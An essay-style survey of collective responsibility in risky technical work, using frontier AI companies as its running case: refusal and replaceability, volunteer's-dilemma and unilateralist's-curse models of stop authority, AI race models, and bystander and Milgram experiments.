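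Glover calls this sort of influence a spiral when it repeats, as when votes for a small party persuade more people that it can win. Spirals can also run downwards. If the company dismisses Priya and replaces her by Monday, her colleagues may conclude that refusing is pointless. Glover admits that it is often impossible to say where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, so the eight-week figure depends on a guess about persuasion. But he also thinks that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", which could matter on later projects even if this one finishes on time.

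### Contributions that trigger nothing

Some harms may have no threshold that one person's action could cross. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses a case adapted from Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart bound for 10,000 men suffering from thirst in the desert. Together the pints would relieve the men's suffering, but one pint gives each man only an extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel. If so, adding a pint does not have even a small chance of a large effect that could be counted in its expected value.

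Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If one more switch never changes how he feels, it never changes his answer either, so with all 1,000 switches on he would still say he is not in pain, which is absurd. Kagan concludes that at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel. The argument has the form of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky replies that the paradox is a problem for everyone and proves nothing about thresholds.

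Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making the difference. A pint of water can be progress towards relieving the men's thirst even if no man would notice its absence. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that not every causal contribution counts, because some are superfluous. Pouring a pint into a cart that already holds more than the men can drink would presumably be superfluous. She doesn't think Kutz's appeal to taking part is enough on its own, because a person can hardly see a useless act as her share of a joint effort.

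An extra day of safety testing may be more like a pint of water than like the twentieth refusal. There may be no single day whose loss turns a careful company into a careless one, but a company that keeps cutting days will become careless. Nefsky's account explains why an evaluator might insist on the extra day anyway. It is less useful for deciding what she should give up for it, because she can't weigh "this would help" against her salary the way she could weigh an expected delay.

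### What a replacement would do differently

None of this helps Glover's scientist, whose problem is that a rival would do the work if he refused. Venkatesh discusses the same problem using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who hears that another scientist will take a chemical-weapons job if he declines it. If the rival would do equivalent work, George has no chance of being pivotal, so the expected difference he makes by accepting is zero.

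A replacement seldom does exactly the same work. The direct effect of declining a job is the difference between what the person would have done in it and what the likely replacement does, plus the effect of any delay. Suppose that Priya would have stayed for two years, that the company takes three months to fill her post, and that her successor works at 90 per cent of her speed. The company loses three months of her work while the post is vacant and about two more because her successor is slower. Her refusal therefore deprives the company of roughly a fifth of the two years of work she would have done.

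The successor may also differ from George in ways that matter more than speed. As Venkatesh notes, he might pursue more dangerous research, in which case George does some good by accepting the job. The successor also leaves another job, and if it was on a similar project at a rival company, part of the lost work is lost there instead.

Glover lists further effects that people forget when they say that someone else will take the job if they don't. A scientist who declines a weapons job can look for useful research instead, while the rival who takes it might not have chosen his other work for its usefulness. The scientist's refusal may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover is sceptical of taking the job and working as slowly as possible without being sacked,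 because constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life and self-disgust may weaken the motives behind the plan. But he admits that these effects can also favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work may have little influence to lose and need the salary badly.

### Safety-minded people at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies employ many people who fear what the companies are building. Anthropic defends its own existence with the replaceability argument that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. An engineer can make the same argument for taking a job at one of these companies. If she declines, someone of similar ability but with fewer worries will take it. In the job, she may be the one who insists on reporting a failed test, and she will learn things about the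 company's models that outsiders cannot.

Opponents, including campaigners who want frontier development to stop, reply that she is overestimating how different she will be. Her pay, friends and daily work will all push her toward the company's view. Even if she keeps her own views, she may lack the power to act on them. The evaluator in the invented company reported all nine failures, and the company released the model anyway. Her reputation may also reassure regulators and recruits who ought to stay worried. Safety work can also bring a release forward by making a product easier to sell.

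Replaceability weakens the arguments both for and against taking the job. If 50 equally careful people applied for the same safety job, the engineer adds little to safety by taking it, but she also adds little to the company's speed. She can treat her contribution to speed as replaceable and still take full credit for her safety work only if good engineers are plentiful and careful ones are scarce. That may be true, but a hiring manager would know more about the other applicants than she does.

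The kind of job matters too. On a safety team, her likely replacement is another safety-minded person. On a team that makes models more capable, the replacement is more likely to be someone without her worries, so her care would make more difference there. But most of that team's work advances the technology she fears. The argument for joining is therefore most persuasive for the job that is hardest to defend, and she would need some reason to think her care will affect particular decisions. Having stop authority would be a good reason, while a general hope of improving the culture is a weaker one, especially if she could do useful work at a regulator or a university instead.

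### When one company declines and another signs

Companies can be replaceable too. Venkatesh takes an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, in which a clothing manufacturer that improves its workers' conditions may lose its orders to a harsher rival, and the harm continues.

Something similar seemed to happen in early 2026. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department, refused to give up contractual limits on their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models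 for the department's classified networks.

Anthropic had been willing to supply the models, and its dispute with the department was about how the department could use them. This would be a clear case of replacement if Anthropic had aimed to keep frontier AI away from the military, but given its actual aim, the relevant comparison is between the terms it refused and the terms OpenAI accepted. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and after criticism it announced stronger wording on surveillance in early March. Critics answered that the agreement still allowed all lawful uses, so its limits might add little to existing law. If OpenAI was right, the department lost a supplier when Anthropic refused but was still bound by the limits. The publicity may even have helped OpenAI get those limits, though OpenAI might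 have asked for them anyway. If the critics were right, the department replaced a stricter supplier with a more permissive one.

The replacement was also less complete than the speed of the announcement suggests. Trump allowed agencies up to six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and moving staff and software to a new model takes time even after an agreement is signed. The effect on other companies took longer to emerge. A firm that saw Anthropic lose its government business might decide never to refuse, which would be one of Glover's downward spirals. But the consequences of refusing, and so the lesson for the next company, depended partly on the courts. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

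### When choices are correlated

Priya's calculation treated her colleagues' choices as independent of her own. But the engineers probably trained at similar universities and read the same reports about the project, so whatever persuades Priya to refuse may well persuade some of her colleagues, even if they never speak to each other.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this should affect her choice. Under causal decision theory, she should count only what her act would cause. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that she would expect to accompany the best results if she learned that she had done it. Suppose she regards herself as typical and starts out thinking it equally likely that engineers like her refuse with probability 5 or 15 per cent. If she refuses, the probability of the higher figure rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If she carries on working, it falls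 to 47 per cent. The chance of a year's delay is then about 11 per cent if she refuses and 5 per cent if she doesn't, a difference of about 25 days in expected delay. On the causal view, her choice cannot alter what her colleagues are like, so she keeps the odds at 50–50 and expects refusing to cause about ten days' delay.

The main objection to evidential decision theory is that it confuses causing a good result with getting evidence of one. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Quitting would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change her genes, so quitting for that reason seems foolish. Some defenders reply that a smoker who notices her craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking adds none. On this reply, the theory no longer advises her to quit, but the same reasoning removes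 most of Priya's extra 15 days. Priya knows how she feels about the project before she decides, and that feeling is already her best evidence about her colleagues. If she persuades them by refusing publicly, however, that effect counts under both theories.

### "What should we do?"

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed a different approach, called team reasoning, in which a person asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that would be best for the group, and does her part in it. In their basic example, two players each choose High or Low without speaking. They win a large prize if both choose High, a small prize if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is obviously right, but a player who asks only "What should I do?" cannot reach that conclusion without first assuming something about the other player, who is in the same position.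 A player who asks what the pair should do can see at once that both should choose High.

If a year's delay is worth more to the engineers than 20 of their jobs, team reasoning recommends a plan in which 20 of them refuse, perhaps chosen by lot. Each of the 20 is then pivotal, like the customers in Kagan's group of 25. A prudent team would choose 25 instead, in case a few back out. If all 25 are expected to refuse, none is pivotal, and each could reason that the plan will succeed without her. If enough of them reason that way, it fails. Someone who reasons as a member of the team does her part because the plan is best for the team, whether or not her refusal turns out to be needed.

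The main objection to team reasoning is that a person can reason as a member of a team that does not exist. If Priya does her part and nobody else does, she loses her job and the project still finishes on time. Sugden therefore makes team reasoning depend on assurance that the others are reasoning in the same way, and Bacharach considered teams whose best plan allows for some members failing to take part. Both answers are sensible, but they again require judging what other people are likely to do. Team reasoning also does not determine which team a person should reason for. Bacharach treated identifying with a group as a psychological fact about how someone sees the situation, which reasoning alone does not settle. Priya might refuse if she thinks of herself as one of 100 engineers, but carry on if she thinks of herself as part of the company.

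## Formal models of who should be able to start or stop a project

Delaying Priya's project took 20 refusals, but sometimes one person's warning is enough. Suppose ten engineers have seen the same alarming test result, and their project will halt if any one of them reports it. Whoever reports it will lose some goodwill and spend a week in meetings, so each engineer would prefer that a colleague do it.

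### When one warning is enough

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Every member of a group gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all choose at the same time. Each member's best choice depends on what the others do. An engineer should report the result if she expects everyone else to keep quiet, but should keep quiet if she expects a colleague to report it.

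If the engineers are alike and can't consult each other, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. Here, each engineer acts with a probability that makes acting and keeping quiet equally attractive. Let *q* be the probability that any one of them keeps quiet, and *N* the size of the group. Acting gives her *b* − *c*. Keeping quiet gives her *b* unless the other *N* − 1 all keep quiet too, so its expected value is *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). The two are equal when *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that all *N* keep quiet is *q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

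If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, an illustrative figure, the results are:

| Group size | Chance that each person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | just under 20% |

More witnesses make a warning less likely. An extra engineer might give the warning herself, but her presence makes the others less willing to act, and the second effect is slightly larger. Diekmann links the game to diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less ready to act when others could act instead. Psychologists had already studied this in laboratory emergencies. The engineers gain nothing by hoping for a volunteer, since each expects a payoff of *b* − *c*, the same as if she always reported the result herself.

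A company can make engineers less likely to all stay quiet by making it easier to report a problem. If the burden of reporting were only 2 per cent of the benefit, the chance that ten engineers all keep quiet would fall from 17 per cent to 1.3 per cent. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) suggests instead increasing the damage that follows if nobody acts, which seems a reckless way to encourage reports about a dangerous technology.

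The game also has equilibria in which one particular engineer always gives the warning and the other nine rely on her. This is a formal reason why it may be better to give one person the forward-looking responsibility to report than to tell all ten that safety is everyone's job. But if she is ill and the other nine have stopped looking for problems, no one gives the warning.

Two changes make the game more realistic. The first lets the engineers watch each other, as in one version that *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses. Each decides how long to wait in the hope that someone else will go first, and the delay leaves them all worse off. The second lets the cost of acting fall as more people volunteer. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), it falls steeply, and if it is low enough to begin with, a larger group can be more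 likely to act. A letter that 30 employees sign together probably fits that version better than Diekmann's.

### When one mistake is enough

Diekmann's engineers know that somebody ought to act. Often people disagree about whether anyone should act, and the wrong person may go ahead. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that any one of 20 people can do something harmful, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent.

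When many people can each take a harmful action alone, it will happen if even one of them underestimates the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought that a few rabbits would do little harm.

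In their model, an act has a true value for the common good, and each person's estimate of it equals that value plus a random error. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero. Nobody is selfish, and people underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it. In a large group the average estimate will be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to be further above the truth the larger the group. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person alone will mistakenly act 16 per cent of the time, while at least one member of a group of four will do so about half the time.

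The same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. Stop authority is a veto of this kind. If 20 employees each have stop authority and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a sound project to be dangerous, they will halt 64 per cent of sound projects.

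Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious way to follow it is to share data and reasoning before acting. This isn't always possible, because people may not know who else is in their position, or some of them may want to keep the information itself secret. They may also still disagree after sharing it.

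Another way is for each person to ask what the act would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable in the group, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner has probably overestimated the prize. In one of the paper's examples, a person should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when one other person could act, or 1 when three others could.

The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but defer to others on whether to act, for instance by following the law or holding a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide works nearly as well as the full calculation, because only one person can then make the mistake. A majority vote does better. If the true value is −1 and five people can act, at least one of them acts 58 per cent of the time, but a majority favours acting only 3 per cent of the time.

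*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that perfectly rational people would not simply follow their own estimates. Suppose that any of 15 scientists could publish a paper that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and that each scientist's impression of it is right 75 per cent of the time. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their impressions, at least one of them publishes it 99 per cent of the time. But a scientist who thinks the paper useful affects the outcome only if the other 14 keep quiet, and their silence suggests that she is wrong. If they all reason like this and always keep quiet, their silence is no longer evidence, so she should trust her own impression. In the equilibrium between these extremes, a scientist who thinks the paper useful publishes it about 15 per cent of the time. A harmful paper then still appears 43 per cent of the time, and a useful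 one stays unpublished 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so the scientists gain much more from talking to each other than from reasoning well alone.

### Objections to a norm of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, using the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that people who act alone already face punishment, lost promotions and the disapproval of friends, so a further norm against it would mostly slow progress. He thinks the exceptions, such as sharing weapons technology, are cases where people already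 understand the harm.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that this deference has weakened in science, where honours now go to whoever is first.

Which bias is stronger probably depends on who is acting. An employee who reports a fault faces all the pressures on Hornbein's list. A company that releases a model before its rivals is more likely to earn money and praise. A norm of conformity therefore seems to suit the company better than the employee, although the same mathematics applies to both.

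A second objection is that institutions already catch many individual mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. He argues that she should pass it on even if she is too optimistic, because later trials exist to catch her mistake. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

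The choice of voters can also bias the result. A vote limited to those able to act excludes people who could have developed the ability but decided it was a bad idea. A vote among the companies building a dangerous technology has this flaw. It also excludes people who will never build the technology, though the result may affect them most.

### One key or two

A company can decide how many people must agree before work stops. Suppose ten people watch an experiment, and each has a key to turn if they think it should stop. Each notices a real danger with probability 0.3 and raises a false alarm on a safe run with probability 0.02, and their judgements are independent. These numbers, and the variations on them below, are illustrative.

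Suppose ten people judge each run independently, and each would vote to stop 30 per cent of dangerous runs and 2 per cent of safe ones. If one vote is enough to stop a run, the group stops 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent, of dangerous runs and 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent, of safe ones. If two votes are needed, runs with exactly one vote against them go ahead. This lowers the share of dangerous runs stopped by 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or about 12 percentage points, to 85 per cent, and the share of safe runs stopped by about 17 points, to 1.6 per cent.

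| Keys needed | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs stopped if half give no visible sign | Dangerous runs stopped if people act on half their alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 18% | 50% | 80% |
| Two | 85% | 1.6% | 50% | 46% |
| Three | 62% | 0.1% | 49% | 18% |

Whether to require a second key depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm they do compared with needless halts. If ten runs in every 1,000 are dangerous, the one-key rule stops 9.7 of them and halts 181 safe runs, while the two-key rule stops 8.5 and halts 16. The one-key rule therefore prevents 1.2 more disasters but causes 165 more needless halts, so it is better if a disaster does more than about 136 times as much harm as a halt. An outbreak is easily that much worse than a lost afternoon, but the answer is less obvious if each halt takes a month.

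Only about one in 20 halts under the one-key rule would be for a real danger, so people could learn to ignore them. One compromise lets one person stop the work for a day but requires a second to agree before the halt can last longer. This reduces the disruption from false alarms without forcing the first person to find an ally while the danger grows. It is useful only where a day's delay is safe and the work can resume afterwards.

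How to interpret a lone alarm also depends on the organisation. In this example, one alarm and nine silences are slightly more likely on a safe run than on a dangerous one. But this pattern is evidence of safety only if all ten people looked at the same run and were willing to speak. When the evaluator in the invented company found nine failures, the silence of people who had never seen her results was no evidence that she was wrong.

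### When the key-holders are not independent

The calculation changes a great deal if the ten people rely on the same information. Suppose that half of all dangers never show up on the screen they all watch, and that each person has a 0.6 probability of noticing any danger that does. Each still catches 30 per cent of dangers on average, so testing staff individually would not reveal the problem. But the group now catches only 50 per cent, under either rule, because adding key-holders does not help detect dangers that the screen does not show.

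False alarms can have a common cause too. Suppose they all come from a faulty gauge that misreads on 4 per cent of safe runs, and each person believes a misreading half the time. Each person still has a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but the two-key rule now halts almost 4 per cent of safe runs instead of 1.6 per cent, because requiring a second key doesn't filter out an error that everyone shares. Giving two of the ten people a different source of information would probably help more than adding ten more people who watch the same screen.

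Shared incentives, by contrast, can suppress everyone's alarms at once. If a launch bonus makes everyone act on only half of the alarms they would otherwise raise, the one-key rule still stops 80 per cent of dangerous runs, but the two-key rule stops only 46 per cent. Requiring agreement is therefore much riskier in a company where people hesitate to speak up. This hesitation is likely to be worst just before a deadline, when all ten people want to launch and mistakes may also be most likely.

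The number of keys needed to stop a project changes how the key-holders behave. If one is enough, each may wait for another to act, as in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma. If two are needed, the first person to turn a key may annoy her colleagues and still fail to stop anything.

### Races between companies

A whole company may also hesitate to stop if it expects its rivals to continue. Economists and philosophers model this as a race, usually treating each company as a single decision-maker. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The winner's safety level, *s*, is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0,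 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

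If *µ* is 1 and the enmity *e* is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but four teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and half of their races end in disaster. Merging the four teams into two would remove the risk, and so would halving the enmity between them. Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk among the four teams. The chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 68 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 61 per cent if every team knows everyone's. This is because a team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, or when it is leading and knows a rival is close behind.

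*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build artificial general intelligence first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative.

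That can be rational because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper, a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost a firm 100, winning safely would bring it 50, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent even if the firm stays out. Building the technology then has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100, or −40. A firm that stays out expects to lose 60. A firm that joins, with a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, expects to lose only 56. Joining is therefore the better choice for the firm as long as it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 3.6 percentage points. A company that reasons this way is making the same replaceability argument as Glover's scientist.

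In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can also make the technology safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then put resources into both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make the technology less safe in a market with two companies but safer in a market with ten.

### One company's restraint

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. But in Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one of several evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize for winning is large compared with what every survivor keeps. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times as large, and if it is smaller than that, the others speed up.

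Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, labs need a reduction of only *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, because the delay applies to all of them and none loses its place. A racing lab needs *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. The first term is larger than *r* because each of the *N* labs counts only its own share of the harm it might cause. The second term is the value of getting ahead. In it, *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs, Gan puts the required reduction at 0.25 per cent a month under a common rule and 8.3 per cent in a race.

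On those figures, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. These results are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and chose the value of *κ* that makes labs race at that speed. The comparison shows how much a race could matter if the scenario were right.

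Most of these models have companies choose once and never respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms pause, watch each other and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a shared risk of disaster begins when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth rises by 5 per cent a year, half of the difference between the gain and the loss. If the risk of disaster is constant and below 5 per cent a year, restraint can't last. If it is above 10 per cent, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never will. Between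 5 and 10 per cent, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, in an older model, found that information increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to punish a rival that breaks a truce. Transparency therefore looks more valuable if companies can respond to what they learn.

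### What the race models leave out

All these models assume that being first brings a large reward, and their conclusions depend heavily on this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Competition can also cause too much waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may delay a product to learn from rivals' experiments, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma.

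The models also leave out what happens inside a company. They give each company a single view of the risk, but in the invented company the evaluator and the committee held different views, and the company acted on the committee's. The models also don't count most of the harm to people outside the industry, so even the common rule that suits Gan's labs best may let them move too fast for everyone else.

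Combining the two kinds of model suggests that a racing company will also choose the wrong rule for its keys. If it is one of three equal labs, it bears the whole loss from halting its own work but only a third of the labs' losses from a disaster it causes. In the earlier example, it would adopt the one-key rule only if the three labs' combined losses from a disaster were more than about 410 times the loss from a halt, instead of 136 times. This threshold would be even higher if halting also let a rival get ahead.

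## Experiments on responsibility in groups

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that as a group grows, each member becomes less likely to act and the chance that anyone acts falls slightly. Experiments support the first prediction much better than the second.

### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) seated New York University students, most of them women, alone in small rooms and asked them to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, said he was going to die, choked and went silent. His voice and all the others the student heard were tape recordings. Only the current speaker's microphone worked, so the student could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help. The experimenters varied how many other people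 each student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room.

| Other listeners | Students tested | Reported by the end of the seizure | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The figures in the last column come from a formula in the paper, which treats the listeners as acting independently. By the end of the seizure, the victim's chance of getting help was about the same whether one person or five heard him, but help came later in the larger group. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had a roughly even chance of having reported the seizure, while the calculated chance that any of five listeners had done so was zero.

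Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why people are slower to help when others are listening. The duty to help seems shared, the blame for not helping also seems shared, and somebody else may already have acted. Their experiment can't separate these reasons. This matters to a company because announcing who has already reported a fault would address only the third.

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still deciding whether to help. Personality scales, including measures of alienation and social responsibility, did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that the presence of others had not affected what they did, although the table shows that it had.

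### Danger and street fights

Many researchers have since found the same pattern, known as the bystander effect. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. If readiness to help follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with others present would be less ready to help than a randomly chosen person alone about 60 per cent of the time.

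The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations, when the bystanders knew one another, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly, and that the alarm they feel moves them to act.

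This is not very reassuring about the evaluator's report in the invented company. The nine failures she found might mean an outbreak or nothing, and there is no obvious emergency. Her colleagues know one another, which should help. But they also have careers to protect, and the risks of speaking up would be social rather than physical. The bystander effect was stronger when the risks of helping were not physical.

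Outside the laboratory, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict in 91 per cent of cases, although most bystanders did nothing. On average, 16 were present and just under four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by about 1.1.

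These results do not refute Darley and Latané's findings, because the footage cannot show whether any of the four people who stepped in would have done so sooner alone. It shows only that a larger crowd can make up for each member being less ready to help. The study defined intervention broadly, counting even an open-handed calming gesture, but missed anyone who shouted because the cameras recorded no sound. Darley and Latané's research began with a newspaper report that 38 witnesses watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, though later work cited by Philpot and colleagues questions that report.

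A street fight differs from a doubtful safety test in ways that make people more likely to intervene. Everyone can see the fight and who is already helping, and a passer-by needs nobody's permission to step in. But if ten engineers each know a small part of what is wrong, adding ten more does not guarantee that anyone will understand the whole problem.

### A colleague at the switch

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men from around New Haven for what he told them was a study of learning. An experimenter instructed each man to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. In the best-known versions, about 65 per cent of participants continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, despite the learner's protests.

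Milgram also ran a version in which the participant only helped with the learning test while a second man, secretly working for Milgram, pressed the switches. Of 40 participants, 37 stayed to the end. Most staff of a large organisation are in this position, because they do necessary work while someone else takes the step that causes harm. In another version, two apparent fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants went on to 450 volts. Colleagues can therefore make refusal much more likely, as well as less likely.

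Milgram thought that people under an authority stop seeing themselves as responsible for their actions and become instruments of someone else's wishes. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed that they were helping science. They point to the experimenter's scripted responses to participants who hesitated. If participants were simply obeying, the response most like an order, which told them that they had no choice, should have worked best. It worked badly, and in a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, no participant who heard it continued.

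Recordings of Milgram's interviews with participants complicate both accounts. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz found in 2017 that participants who had continued to the end most often said they did not think the learner was being harmed. Some may have seen through the deception, while others may have trusted Yale not to let anyone get hurt. They also had a motive to excuse themselves, because they had just appeared to give a stranger a 450-volt shock.

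If Milgram was right, an organisation could make its staff more willing to stop by telling them clearly that they may refuse. If Haslam and Reicher are right, this would help less, because the employees who believe most strongly in the mission would see no reason to refuse. If people continue because they assume the institution has made things safe, they need accurate information about the danger more than courage. The engineer who hears only a rumour about his filter is probably closest to this last case.

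### One of eight

Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested whether people act on that excuse. Some participants decided alone whether to take money and let a mouse die. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if any member chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups.

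One participant's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the others independently takes the money with probability 0.4. The chance that all seven refuse is then 0.6^7, or about 3 per cent, so a participant who refuses in order to save the mice will almost certainly give up the money without saving them. In the rare case where her choice is decisive, it determines whether eight mice live, instead of one. On average, taking the money therefore causes 8 × 0.6^7, or about 0.22, mouse deaths.

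That calculation depends on what she expects the others to do. If each of them takes the money with a probability of 10 per cent, her taking it kills nearly four more mice on average, so she has a stronger reason to refuse than she would have alone. The reason is equally strong in both situations when the probability is about 26 per cent. Someone who says that her choice makes no difference is therefore assuming that others in the group will take the money.

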